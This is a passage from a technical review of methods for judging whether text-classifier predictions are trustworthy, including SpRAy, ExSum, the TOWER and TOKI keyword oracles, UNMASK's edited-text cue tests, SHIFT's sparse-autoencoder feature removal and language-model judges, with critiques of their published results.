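SpRAy also saved less labour than one might expect. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heat maps as points and drew the groups by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut would have found the same groups. At five seconds per image, someone who knew about the shortcut could have sorted all 1,000 images by hand in under an hour and a half.

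Some of these failures would be useful to a developer looking for unknown shortcuts. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy missed the colour difference between images from two hospitals and picked out images with a black bar across them. In a set of face images, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat both results as distractions because they were looking for other features. But the black bar appeared in only one class, so a classifier might well have learned to use it.

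Sorting could be easier for text, since a program can group the explanations that share a high-scoring word. That would collect all the predictions based on "Posting", but it might miss those based on the names of frequent posters, because each name is a different word.

### Turning many explanations into a few rules

People who read a few explanations usually draw a general conclusion from them, such as "this classifier ignores words like 'the'". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, devised a way to check such conclusions against a large set of explanations. Ribeiro is also the first author of the original LIME paper. A rule in ExSum (short for "explanation summary") specifies a kind of word and the range in which its importance scores should fall. Each rule has three measures:

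- **Coverage** is the share of all the words in the texts to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- **Sharpness** is the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word would fall outside the range. A rule that allowed any score would always be valid, but its sharpness would be zero.

In one film-review sentence, the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" scored at least that high, so a reader who expected them all to do so would usually be wrong. A rule for predicting their scores was right 90% of the time only when it allowed any score from −0.01 to 1. From a range that wide, a reader learns little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive label.

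Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who generalised from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Those who started from a belief about how the classifier worked were right only 50% to 66% of the time, even after 30 explanations. Those who relied only on the scores they had seen were right 82% to 88% of the time after 30, but their ranges were wide. Submodular pick generally made readers' conclusions less accurate, because it favours explanations containing words the reader has not yet seen and so shows too few examples of common words.

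The researchers also spent about three hours writing nine rules of their own, using 300 sentences and a program that adjusted the ranges. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules were right about 89% of the time, but their sharpness was only 26%, so a randomly chosen score would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time. The rules described the classifier only roughly, even though the researchers had worked carefully.

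One of the rules concerned people's names, the same kind of shortcut as "Spielberg". The researchers first suspected that names counted in a film's favour, because several actors' and directors' names had positive scores. When they checked more sentences, about 91% of the names had scores close to zero, so the general fault suggested by the first few explanations was mostly absent.

But the other 9% could include a few names that the classifier does rely on, so the rule can easily miss a rare shortcut. The ExSum program lets users list the words that break a rule, but they have to think to look. They also have to choose the properties that define the rules, such as a word's part of speech or how positive it is. To write a rule about newsgroup headers, someone would first have to think of marking which words came from a header.

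### Judging words instead of predictions

A person can also judge a word once and apply the verdict wherever the word appears. One verdict on "Posting", for example, covers the 22% of newsgroup training messages that contained it. The verdict still holds after retraining, because a new version of the classifier doesn't change what the word means.

Judging words can also be quick. In Ribeiro and colleagues' word-deletion experiment, each worker saw ten explanations of ten words each and took 3.6 minutes per round on average. The three rounds that improved the newsgroup classifier therefore took just under 11 minutes of labour. When the explanations came from random texts, the workers removed 157 words instead of about 200, and the classifiers improved less.

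The time needed to judge words by hand depends on the size of the vocabulary rather than on the number of predictions. Suppose 10,000 words ever appear near the top of a two-class classifier's explanations, and judging each word takes five seconds. One person could judge them all in 14 hours, including the rare ones that submodular pick would skip. With twenty classes, each word would need a separate verdict for each class, and the work would take 278 hours. New words would need verdicts as they appeared.

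Judging words without their context saves labour, but it was also the weakness of Wang and Culotta's word labels, because one judgement cannot fit every use of "joke", "not" or an identity word. Judging words also cannot catch a shortcut such as the length of a text, which does not depend on any particular word.

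## Automating the judgement with word relatedness: TOWER and TOKI

A program could judge words far faster than a person if it could measure how closely each word is related to a class. In 2024, Cho and colleagues built an oracle called TOWER on this idea. Within months, Tung and colleagues, including Cho, followed with TOKI (Trustworthiness Oracle through Keyword Identification). Both compare the words in an explanation, directly or indirectly, with the name of the predicted class.

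### Measuring relatedness

Both programs rely on word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a computer learns it from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow that *a* represents. The result is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. "Bank" is (3, 4), "loan" is (4, 3) and "penguin" is (4, −3), so all three arrows have length 5. The similarity of "bank" and "loan" is 24/25, or 0.96, and the similarity of "bank" and "penguin" is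 0.

An oracle also needs a similarity threshold above which two words count as related. TOWER and TOKI both use a threshold derived from 64,000 word pairs. Tung and colleagues took 1,000 of the most common English words and looked up their one-word synonyms in a dictionary, which gave about 32,000 related pairs. They added 32,000 random pairs to represent unrelated words. A program then searched for the threshold that best separated the two groups, balancing false positives against false negatives. Each embedding model needs its own threshold because some models place all words closer together than others do.

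This procedure is poorly suited to the purpose because it sets the threshold using synonyms. Related words that are not synonyms, such as "penguin" and "Antarctica", may fall below it. Opposites such as "excellent" and "terrible" may exceed it, because they occur in the same kinds of sentence and so can have similar embeddings.

### TOWER

TOWER judges a prediction in four steps.

1. LIME lists the words that contributed most to the prediction.
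2. Embedding models, of which Cho and colleagues used five, measure the similarity between each word and the name of the predicted class.
3. The threshold separates related words from unrelated ones.
4. If the words are clearly related to the class overall, the verdict is "trustworthy". If they are clearly unrelated, it is "untrustworthy". A band in between gives "undefined".

Several settings still have to be chosen, such as the width of that band. Cho and colleagues wanted to choose them without paying people for verdicts, so they trained about 1,600 classifiers on data with added noise. They assumed that classifiers trained on noisier data would make fewer trustworthy predictions, and looked for the settings that best reflected this. TOWER detected a fall in trustworthiness as the noise increased.

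An oracle can pass this test and still judge single predictions poorly. Suppose it accepts only 40% of good predictions and 20% of bad ones. If the share of bad predictions rises from 5% to 50%, the share of all predictions it accepts falls from 39% to 30%, which is the right trend even though it rejects most of the good predictions. Noise also imitates shortcuts poorly, because it tends to make a classifier rely on scattered, arbitrary words, whereas a shortcut can be a few words with a strong and consistent effect.

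TOWER did badly when tested against people's verdicts. Cho and colleagues' judges had assessed 328 predictions and found 21 untrustworthy. TOWER caught about 10 of these (48%), but it rejected about 70 predictions in all, so only 14% of its rejections were right.

The other 60 or so must be mostly good predictions that TOWER rejected. One sentence in the paper describes them as falsely labelled trustworthy, but this cannot be correct, because the judges found only 21 untrustworthy predictions in the whole set, or 35 counting the 14 they called undefined. Wrongly rejecting 60 predictions wastes a reviewer's time, but wrongly passing them would leave faults in place, so the distinction matters to anyone who wants to use TOWER.

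TOWER still did better than chance. Its 70 rejections included ten of the 21 bad predictions, whereas 70 predictions picked at random from this set would have included four or five. But Cho and colleagues selected the sample by TOWER's verdicts, taking roughly equal numbers of each. If TOWER rejects fewer than a third of predictions in ordinary use, the sample contains too many rejections, and the true share of bad predictions it catches is probably below 48%. The 14% is less affected because it concerns only the predictions TOWER rejected.

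Cho and colleagues accept that TOWER was not effective by this test, though they still consider the underlying idea promising.

### How TOKI works

TOKI first builds a list of keywords for each class, then judges other words against those keywords rather than directly against the class name. This is because a word can be related to a class indirectly. Tung and colleagues give the example of "extension", which seems to have little to do with "computer" but is related to "file", which is directly related to "computer".

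It builds the list from the classifier's own training data:

1. **Explain.** Run the explanation method on the training texts that the classifier labels correctly.
2. **Pool.** For each class, collect all the words from those explanations.
3. **Cluster.** Group the words in the pool by the similarity of their embeddings. The method begins with every word in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until they are more than a set distance apart.
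4. **Select.** Average the embeddings in each group and compare the average with the class name. If the similarity reaches the threshold, every word in the group becomes a keyword. All the other words in the pool become non-keywords.

To judge a new prediction, TOKI finds the pool word most similar to each word in the explanation. If that pool word is a keyword, the explanation word counts as related to the class. Otherwise, it counts as unrelated. TOKI then adds up the importance scores of the related words and of the unrelated words, and judges the prediction trustworthy if the related total is at least as large as the unrelated total. Six embedding methods vote on both the keywords and the verdict.

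In the following invented example, a news classifier correctly labels a story "economics". The pool for that class has three groups, and the threshold is 0.40.

| Group | Similarity to "economics" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bank, loan, inflation, shares | 0.55 | Keywords |
| Reuters, reporter | 0.25 | Non-keywords |
| Tuesday | 0.10 | Non-keyword |

The explanation of the new story lists four words:

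| Word | Importance score | Nearest word in the pool | Related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 0.30 | loan | Yes |
| Reuters | 0.25 | Reuters | No |
| Thursday | 0.15 | Tuesday | No |
| prices | 0.12 | inflation | Yes |

The related words add up to 0.42 and the unrelated ones to 0.40, so TOKI labels the prediction trustworthy. Without "prices", the totals would be 0.30 and 0.40, and the label would be "untrustworthy". Almost half of the listed evidence comes from a news agency and a weekday, but TOKI's output is the same as for a prediction with no unrelated words. A developer who wants to catch such cases could look at the two totals instead of the label.

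### What TOKI gets right

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on their benchmark, whose labels come from several procedures. The table gives the results with LIME, next to the accuracy of an oracle that always answers "trustworthy". That accuracy and the last column are calculated from the published scores and counts.

| Predictions | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | TOKI's accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rejections that are right |
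|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | 0.869 | 0.930 | 97.4% | 63.8% | 79% |
| Mental-health posts | 0.620 | 0.878 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 89% |
| Hate speech | 0.908 | 0.933 | 96.1% | 66.1% | 63% |
| Bug reports | 0.980 | 0.958 | About 96% | About 70% | 28% |
| Six classifiers, new labels | 0.922 | 0.922 | 93.8% | 73.7% | 50% |

Accuracy makes TOKI look both better and worse than it is, because so few predictions are untrustworthy. Its score of 0.958 on the bug reports sounds excellent, but an oracle that accepts every prediction scores 0.980 while failing at an oracle's only purpose, catching faults. On the six classifiers the two have equal accuracy, because TOKI catches 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions but also wrongly rejects 14 trustworthy ones.

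Specificity and the share of rejections that are correct are more useful. On the bug reports, TOKI rejects about 110 predictions, and about 31 of them are bad. A person reading only those explanations would find a bad prediction in every three or four, compared with one in fifty among all 2,232. On the six classifiers, the person would read 28 explanations instead of 245 and find 14 of the 19 bad predictions. This would save a lot of reading even if nobody trusted TOKI's verdicts alone, but the bad predictions TOKI passed would go unread.

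Predictions that TOKI passed were also less often untrustworthy than predictions overall. For the mental-health posts, 38% of all predictions were untrustworthy, compared with 13% of those TOKI passed. The corresponding shares were 9% and 3% for hate speech, and 8% and 2% for the six classifiers.

These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's labels. About two-thirds of those labels come from comparing an explanation with words that annotators had marked in advance. Only the labels for the six classifiers come from people who were asked directly whether a prediction was trustworthy. These labels are the closest to manual validation, but they include just 19 untrustworthy predictions, so TOKI's true specificity on them could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%.

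Tung and colleagues also used TOKI's benchmark scores to choose the distance at which it stops merging groups. The best value lay between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the classifier, and they used 0.3 for all of them. Because the best values were fairly close together, choosing the distance this way probably inflates TOKI's scores only a little. Above 0.6 its performance collapses, because the groups become so large that every word counts as a keyword and nearly every prediction is judged trustworthy.

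### The comparison with confidence

Tung and colleagues report in their abstract that TOKI has "142% higher accuracy" than the baseline, which rejects any prediction with a confidence below 0.9. They made this claim in the first version, in October 2024, before adding the bug reports, and repeated it in the abstract for a software engineering conference in June 2025.

The claim cannot be true of accuracy. The baseline's lowest accuracy was 0.615, on the mental-health posts, and a 142% increase would raise it to 1.49, above the maximum of 1. The actual improvements in the first version were as follows.

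| Predictions | Baseline's accuracy | TOKI's accuracy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | 0.771 | 0.930 | 21% |
| Mental-health posts | 0.615 | 0.878 | 43% |
| Hate speech | 0.640 | 0.933 | 46% |
| Six classifiers, new labels | 0.861 | 0.922 | 7% |

TOKI's accuracy on the mental-health posts was 1.43 times the baseline's, so "142% higher" may be a mistake for "142% of". Even with that correction, the figure would describe one of the better results, not a typical one.

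The baseline's published scores for the bug reports contain another mistake, besides the G-mean that does not match the reported sensitivity and specificity. The results table gives a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 20.0% at the 0.9 threshold, but the published version's counts of trustworthy and untrustworthy predictions in each confidence band give about 91.5% and 40%. Using those counts, the baseline's G-mean is about 0.60 instead of 0.31.

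TOKI's G-mean on the bug reports is about 0.8, so it still outperforms the baseline, but by much less than it appears to in the table. It also leads on the other four parts, where its G-mean with LIME ranges from 0.79 to 0.85 and the baseline's is at most 0.63.

### Why the keywords matter

Tung and colleagues also ran a version of TOKI without keywords. It compares each word in the explanation directly with the class name, much as TOWER does.

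| Predictions | Good predictions passed, with keywords | Good predictions passed, without | Bad predictions caught, with keywords | Bad predictions caught, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | 97.4% | 20.9% | 63.8% | 91.5% |
| Mental-health posts | 94.1% | 34.3% | 77.5% | 55.1% |
| Hate speech | 96.1% | 1.4% | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Six classifiers, new labels | 93.8% | 40.3% | 73.7% | 47.4% |

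Without keywords, the oracle rejected nearly every prediction in the hate-speech set. Its high specificity there is worthless, because rejecting every prediction would have caught all the bad ones. On the mental-health posts and the six classifiers, it did worse than chance, accepting a larger share of the bad predictions than of the good ones.

This is consistent with reading most of TOWER's errors as good predictions that it rejected. People express praise, abuse or distress in many words that are not close to the class name, so an oracle that measures only the distance to that name will classify most good reasons as irrelevant. The keywords fix much of this, since a word counts as relevant if it is close to any of them.

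The comparison doesn't show that TOKI would have done well on Cho and colleagues' 328 predictions, because the two groups tested their oracles on different sets. Running TOKI on those predictions would be a useful check, particularly because their labels are direct verdicts on trustworthiness.

### Running time

TOKI needs no human labour once someone has chosen its settings, but it takes a lot of computation. Tung and colleagues ran it on a MacBook with an M3 Pro chip. The times per prediction below are their total times divided by the number of predictions.

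| Predictions | Building the keyword lists, with LIME | One verdict, with LIME | One verdict, with word omission | One verdict, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups and film reviews | 1.4 hours | 3 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Mental-health posts | 55 hours | 115 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Hate speech | 98 hours | 141 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Six classifiers, new labels | 313 hours | 98 seconds | Not tested | Not tested |

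The first row is much faster because it uses small, simple neural networks. The other rows use versions of BERT or similar models, and LIME runs the model on 5,000 variants of every text.

Computing the LIME explanations takes up nearly all of TOKI's running time. On the hate-speech set, TOKI took about 129 hours to judge all 3,306 predictions, and the version without keywords was only 114 seconds faster. Deciding which words are related to the class therefore takes almost no time once the explanations exist. Someone who planned to read the LIME explanations by hand would have to compute them anyway, and could add TOKI's verdicts with very little extra computing time.

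Computing time is a serious obstacle, though, for a developer who wants a verdict on every prediction. A quick reader might judge an explanation in 30 seconds, but the laptop needs 141 seconds to produce it. At that rate, explaining a million predictions a day would keep about 1,600 such laptops running continuously. Laptops are cheaper than reviewers, and a server with graphics processors would be faster, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of predictions.

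Retraining adds to this, because the word pool comes from the classifier's explanations and each new version needs a new pool. Tung and colleagues reply that building the lists is slow but happens only once per batch of predictions. That is a good answer for a yearly audit, but 98 hours on a laptop is too long for a team that retrains several times a day, unless the team splits the work among many machines or keeps using the old keywords.

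Word omission and gradients are fast enough for frequent use, but TOKI matched the benchmark less closely when it used them. Its G-mean on hate speech fell from 0.80 with LIME to 0.70 with omission and 0.55 with gradients. Changing the explanation method also changes the reference labels for that set, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to TOKI itself.

### Keywords from the classifier under test

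TOKI is circular because it judges a classifier using a list of words that came from the same classifier. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, the words it uses as that shortcut enter the list.

Tung and colleagues expect this and argue that a classifier learns valid patterns along with spurious ones, so the pool will contain both kinds of word and the clustering can separate them. TOKI also compares each group with the class name, which does not depend on the classifier. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relied only on header words. Its pool for atheism would contain "Posting", "Host" and similar words. None of their groups would be close to "atheism", so TOKI would have no keywords for the class and would correctly judge every prediction of atheism untrustworthy.

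The reply works less well for a shortcut whose meaning is close to the subject. "Netcom", the internet provider that passed as relevant to cryptography, could easily fall into a group of computing words. If the group as a whole is close enough to "cryptography", "netcom" becomes a keyword and TOKI counts it as good evidence. A human reader could make the same mistake, but might recognise "netcom" as a company name.

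This is more likely because the selection step accepts or rejects whole groups of words. In the invented example, suppose the clustering had put "Reuters" in the same group as "bank" and "loan". The group's average might still be close to "economics", and "Reuters" would then become a keyword. The related words in the explanation would total 0.67 and the unrelated ones 0.15, so a borderline verdict would look like a clear pass.

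Missing words cause errors in the other direction. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword lists are partial, because building complete ones would take too much computing. If the training explanations contain few good words for a class, a good new word may have a non-keyword as its nearest neighbour and count against the prediction. This is most likely with a weak classifier or a small class, although TOKI got its best G-mean on the mental-health posts, where the classifier was least accurate.

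The word pools contain useful information about what a classifier relies on. Tung and colleagues used them to alter texts, and on all ten datasets this caused misclassifications at least as often as an established attack method did.

### Class names and embedding bias

Both oracles need a class name whose meaning an embedding can capture. Cho and colleagues recognise this as a weakness when the name is vague. "Economics" has a large vocabulary of its own, but "normal", the label for inoffensive posts in one of TOKI's test sets, has hardly any. Normal posts may be about football, dinner or the weather, and none of those words is particularly close to "normal". A class name can also have a second meaning. "Spam" is a tinned meat as well as junk mail, so an embedding might place "ham" closer to it than "prize".

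TOKI's keywords help only if the class name is clear enough to select some good groups. If no group reaches the threshold, the class has no keywords and all its predictions fail the check, even when the reasons behind them are sensible. A developer could avoid this by replacing a vague name with a short description or a few hand-picked words. That would bring back some human judgement, but only once for each class.

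Embeddings also pick up associations from their training text. If people often write about a group in connection with abuse, the embedding for that group's name may lie close to "toxic" or "hate", and the oracle may then accept the name as a reason for either label. Cho and colleagues discuss embedding bias as a threat to TOWER. Tung and colleagues also list it as a threat to TOKI, and use a vote among six embedding methods to address it.

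Voting removes the quirks of a single method. One of the six, for example, builds its embeddings from fragments of words, so it can handle misspellings that another does not recognise. But if all six learned from text in which the same group and insults occur together, they will tend to make the same mistake, and voting will not correct it. The published scores for hate speech combine all predictions, so TOKI could agree with the labels 93% of the time and still accept most predictions that rest on an identity word. A developer could test for this by collecting harmless comments that mention such groups, finding the ones the classifier calls toxic, and checking whether TOKI counts the group's name as a keyword for that class.

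## Causal tests and language-model judges

TOKI replaces the human reader with a measure of how closely words are related. Developers can also replace the reader by removing a suspected cue from many texts and checking whether the classifier's predictions change, or by asking a language model to judge the explanation.

### Testing cues with edited texts

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to find cues in a classifier's training data and test whether the classifier relies on them. They ran it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

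1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One such line checks whether the second sentence contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. A program then merges near-duplicates.
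3. The program runs each line of code on all the pairs and keeps the cues that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, in two separate parts of the data. The ten with the best scores go forward.
4. The program looks at pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label. The cue stays in if the classifier wrongly outputs the associated label more often there than on pairs without the cue.
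5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The line of code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without knowing what the label should be. If it gets a different label, GPT-4o tries again.
6. The classifier processes both versions, and the program calculates Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair). UNMASK confirms the cue if Δ*p* averages below −3 percentage points and a significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

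GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns. UNMASK confirmed nine of the final ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 2.9 means the odds of the label are 2.9 times as high when the cue is present.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p* for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
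| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Three of the ten cues measure word overlap, six involve negations or absolute words like "always", and one measures length, so they are not ten separate shortcuts.

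Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier relies on it. That is true, but this cue is a poor example. The test had only 27 usable pairs and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average fall was larger than for two of the cues that UNMASK confirmed, so BERT may well rely on this one too. Removing three of the cues that BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

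### Cues that belong to the task

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two collections of film reviews. The top ten cues in each were words of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "worst". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average change in probability was under 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because sentiment words are what the task is about.

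GPT-4o had to remove the listed words while keeping a favourable review favourable, and BERT still classified the edited review as favourable. The test therefore detects dependence on particular wording, which is not the same as relying on an invalid pattern.

The difference matters for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The cue with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, so UNMASK classifies them as a shortcut. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic by almost any standard. BERT may have failed to detect the same hostility in other words, like the film-review classifier that recognised "banal" but not "insipid".

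The film-review classifiers may still have used shortcuts, even though no sentiment cues were confirmed. UNMASK favours cues that are common and strongly associated with a label, so words like "superb" can easily push names like "Spielberg" out of the top ten.

UNMASK was more useful for identity words. CivilComments labels eight identity groups, and six of UNMASK's ten cues were word lists that together covered all of them except "male" and "female". Removing these six cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. GPT-4o removed all the cues in a comment together, so some of that drop may come from removing an insult in the same comment. But when GPT-4o removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten still passed the test for BERT.

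The researchers then retrained BERT's final layer on data in which each cue was equally common in toxic and harmless comments. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups (toxic and harmless comments for each of the eight identities). This rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups that people had labelled. The two results are effectively equal, because UNMASK's result varied by about 2 points between runs. A simpler search for single words, with the same statistical filter, reached 68.2%, so most of the improvement did not require a language model to suggest the cues.

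### From single predictions to patterns

A confirmed cue tells a developer about the classifier as a whole, but doesn't show which predictions depend on the cue. If removing negations lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points on average, most pairs with a negation may keep their label, and the average doesn't identify which labels would change. UNMASK therefore doesn't provide a trustworthiness oracle in the original sense, although a developer could apply its editing step to a single text.

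Testing patterns makes the work much cheaper. One full run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language-model fees, the price of 48 minutes of crowd work at $12 an hour. The cost doesn't depend on how many predictions the classifier makes. A developer can also reuse the edited texts after retraining, because their correct labels stay the same. To check a new version for known cues, the developer only has to run it on the stored pairs, which is fast enough for a team that retrains several times a day. Finding new cues would take another search.

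A line of code can detect shortcuts based on word counts or lengths, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot detect those based on topic, style or meaning. Code for simple cues can also miss cases. The negation code omits "nobody" and is case-sensitive, so it would find no negation in "Nobody is in a pool". GPT-4o's instructions forbid it to replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym, but the code could not detect such a replacement.

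GPT-4o is also likely to miss rare shortcuts because it searches for patterns that recur within a batch. For a cue in 0.1% of texts, the chance that at least one of the 125 batches contains it twice is only about 9%.

### The human judgement that remains

UNMASK sets its standard of validity by instructing GPT-4o to suggest patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. The standard therefore depends on a person's wording and on GPT-4o's interpretation of it. GPT-4o's suggestions included insults and negation, a disputed case. A developer has to overrule any suggestion they disagree with, but reading ten short descriptions takes only a few minutes.

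The test also depends on the edit leaving the text's correct label unchanged. Qwen3-32B, which checks this, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs. Agreement would probably be higher on typical pairs, because these came from a collection of cases on which people disagree. More directly, one reviewer read 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted and found that 94 had kept their label (49 of the 50 comments and 45 of the 50 sentence pairs). The five doubtful sentence pairs included changes such as "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into something less definite.

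An error rate of one in ten is enough to affect the results for sentence pairs. Suppose a sound classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 90%, and correctly lowers it to 10% when an edit makes the pair neutral. If one edit in ten makes the pair neutral, the average probability falls by 8 points. That drop is well past UNMASK's threshold and about equal to the effect it measured for negation.

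Faulty edits are unlikely to explain everything. If the edits had changed the meaning, the predictions of RoBERTa, a more accurate classifier, should have changed too, but they hardly did for three of the cues on the same edited pairs. The effects on toxicity were also far too large for an error rate of 2% to explain. But if a cue for sentence pairs has an effect of only 7 or 8 points, someone should read the edits before trusting the result.

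### Removing features inside the classifier

Researchers can also remove a cue from the classifier's internal computation instead of editing the text. They first need to find parts of the computation that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks the classifier's internal numbers down into a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as words associated with women.

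In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT. They trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

1. They calculated which features contributed most to the classifier's correct predictions, and found 67.
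2. They read the passages of ordinary text to which each feature responded most strongly, and judged whether the feature was relevant to the person's profession.
3. They set the 55 features they considered irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, they retrained the classifier without those features.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Label matches gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
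|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without the 55 features, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. It took 67 human judgements, and that number doesn't grow with the number of biographies the classifier labels. In principle, SHIFT could also remove a shortcut based on style or topic, if the autoencoder had a feature for it. Marks and colleagues say people can use SHIFT without knowing the shortcut in advance, but they had created this one themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work for someone who didn't know the shortcut.

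In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human reader with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated each feature's connection with gender and with profession from 0 to 4. The researchers compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, after they had adjusted the instructions to reduce disagreements on those same examples. Claude tended to miss connections. Missing a connection with profession could lead the program to remove a feature the classifier should keep.

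A few months later, many of the same researchers dropped the language-model judge, citing its cost and possible biases. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), their set of tests for comparing autoencoders, instead trains a second classifier to recognise gender and removes the features that contribute most to that classifier. This works without a judge only because someone has already identified gender as the shortcut and labelled the biographies by gender.

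People sometimes choose features better than labels do. When Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose 55 features, overall accuracy was the same as with the features they chose themselves, but accuracy in the worst group was 62.9% instead of 76.0%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster method for the same biographies, but its researchers still identified the gender features by hand.

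### Asking a language model for the verdict

A language model can also read an explanation and judge it directly. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) comes closest to testing this for a text classifier. Its classifier predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For ten cases, two explanation methods extracted the passages that had influenced the prediction, and a legal expert separately chose passages that supported the court's finding. A second expert judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one.

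The second expert rejected nine of the ten sets from one method and seven of the ten from the other on both criteria, mainly because they were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". These rejections show the explanations were unusable, but not necessarily that the classifier had relied on a shortcut.

Three language models then judged the same 30 sets. Their agreement with the expert ranged from a kappa of −0.23, worse than chance, to 0.40 for Llama 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's result was 0.05 to 0.71, which covers everything from almost no agreement to quite good agreement. Showing the models some of the expert's verdicts as examples helped Gemma 2 but not Llama. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Namazov and colleagues could not easily enlarge the sample, because the experts' work on ten cases had cost thousands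 of euros.

Other recent measurements vary widely:

| Study | What the models judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) | Explanations of parts of a language model | Kappa of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures |
| *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) | Trustworthiness and coherence of models' own explanations | Correlations of about 0.5 at best, none statistically significant |
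| Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* | LIME and other explanations for a classifier of iris flowers | Not good enough to replace people, in the researchers' view |

The first study suggests that models agree with human annotators on questions where the annotators agree with each other. The annotators had a kappa of 0.80 on the quality of the descriptions, and the models also did well there. The annotators' kappa was only 0.46 on whether a plan for checking an explanation was sound, and the paper treats the models' ratings of those plans as less reliable too.

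The second study's published significance levels imply only about a dozen data points per comparison, so it could easily have missed a real correlation. The models' disagreement is more informative. Two models' trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of 0.86, while the third's had almost no correlation with either. A developer who used only one model could therefore get quite different verdicts depending on the model chosen.

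Lists of word scores may be particularly difficult for language-model judges to interpret. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had two language models use explanations to predict another model's answers. The two judges made exactly the same prediction 53% of the time when the explanation was step-by-step reasoning, but less often when it was based on word scores. They agreed only 14% of the time when a language model had rewritten the explanation.

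High agreement with people would not make a model a good oracle. Rahimi and Jain's human judges accepted 52% of the random highlights, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would also accept 52%. Models and people can also share irrelevant preferences. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both rated longer explanations of product recommendations higher.

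### Plausible text misleads models too

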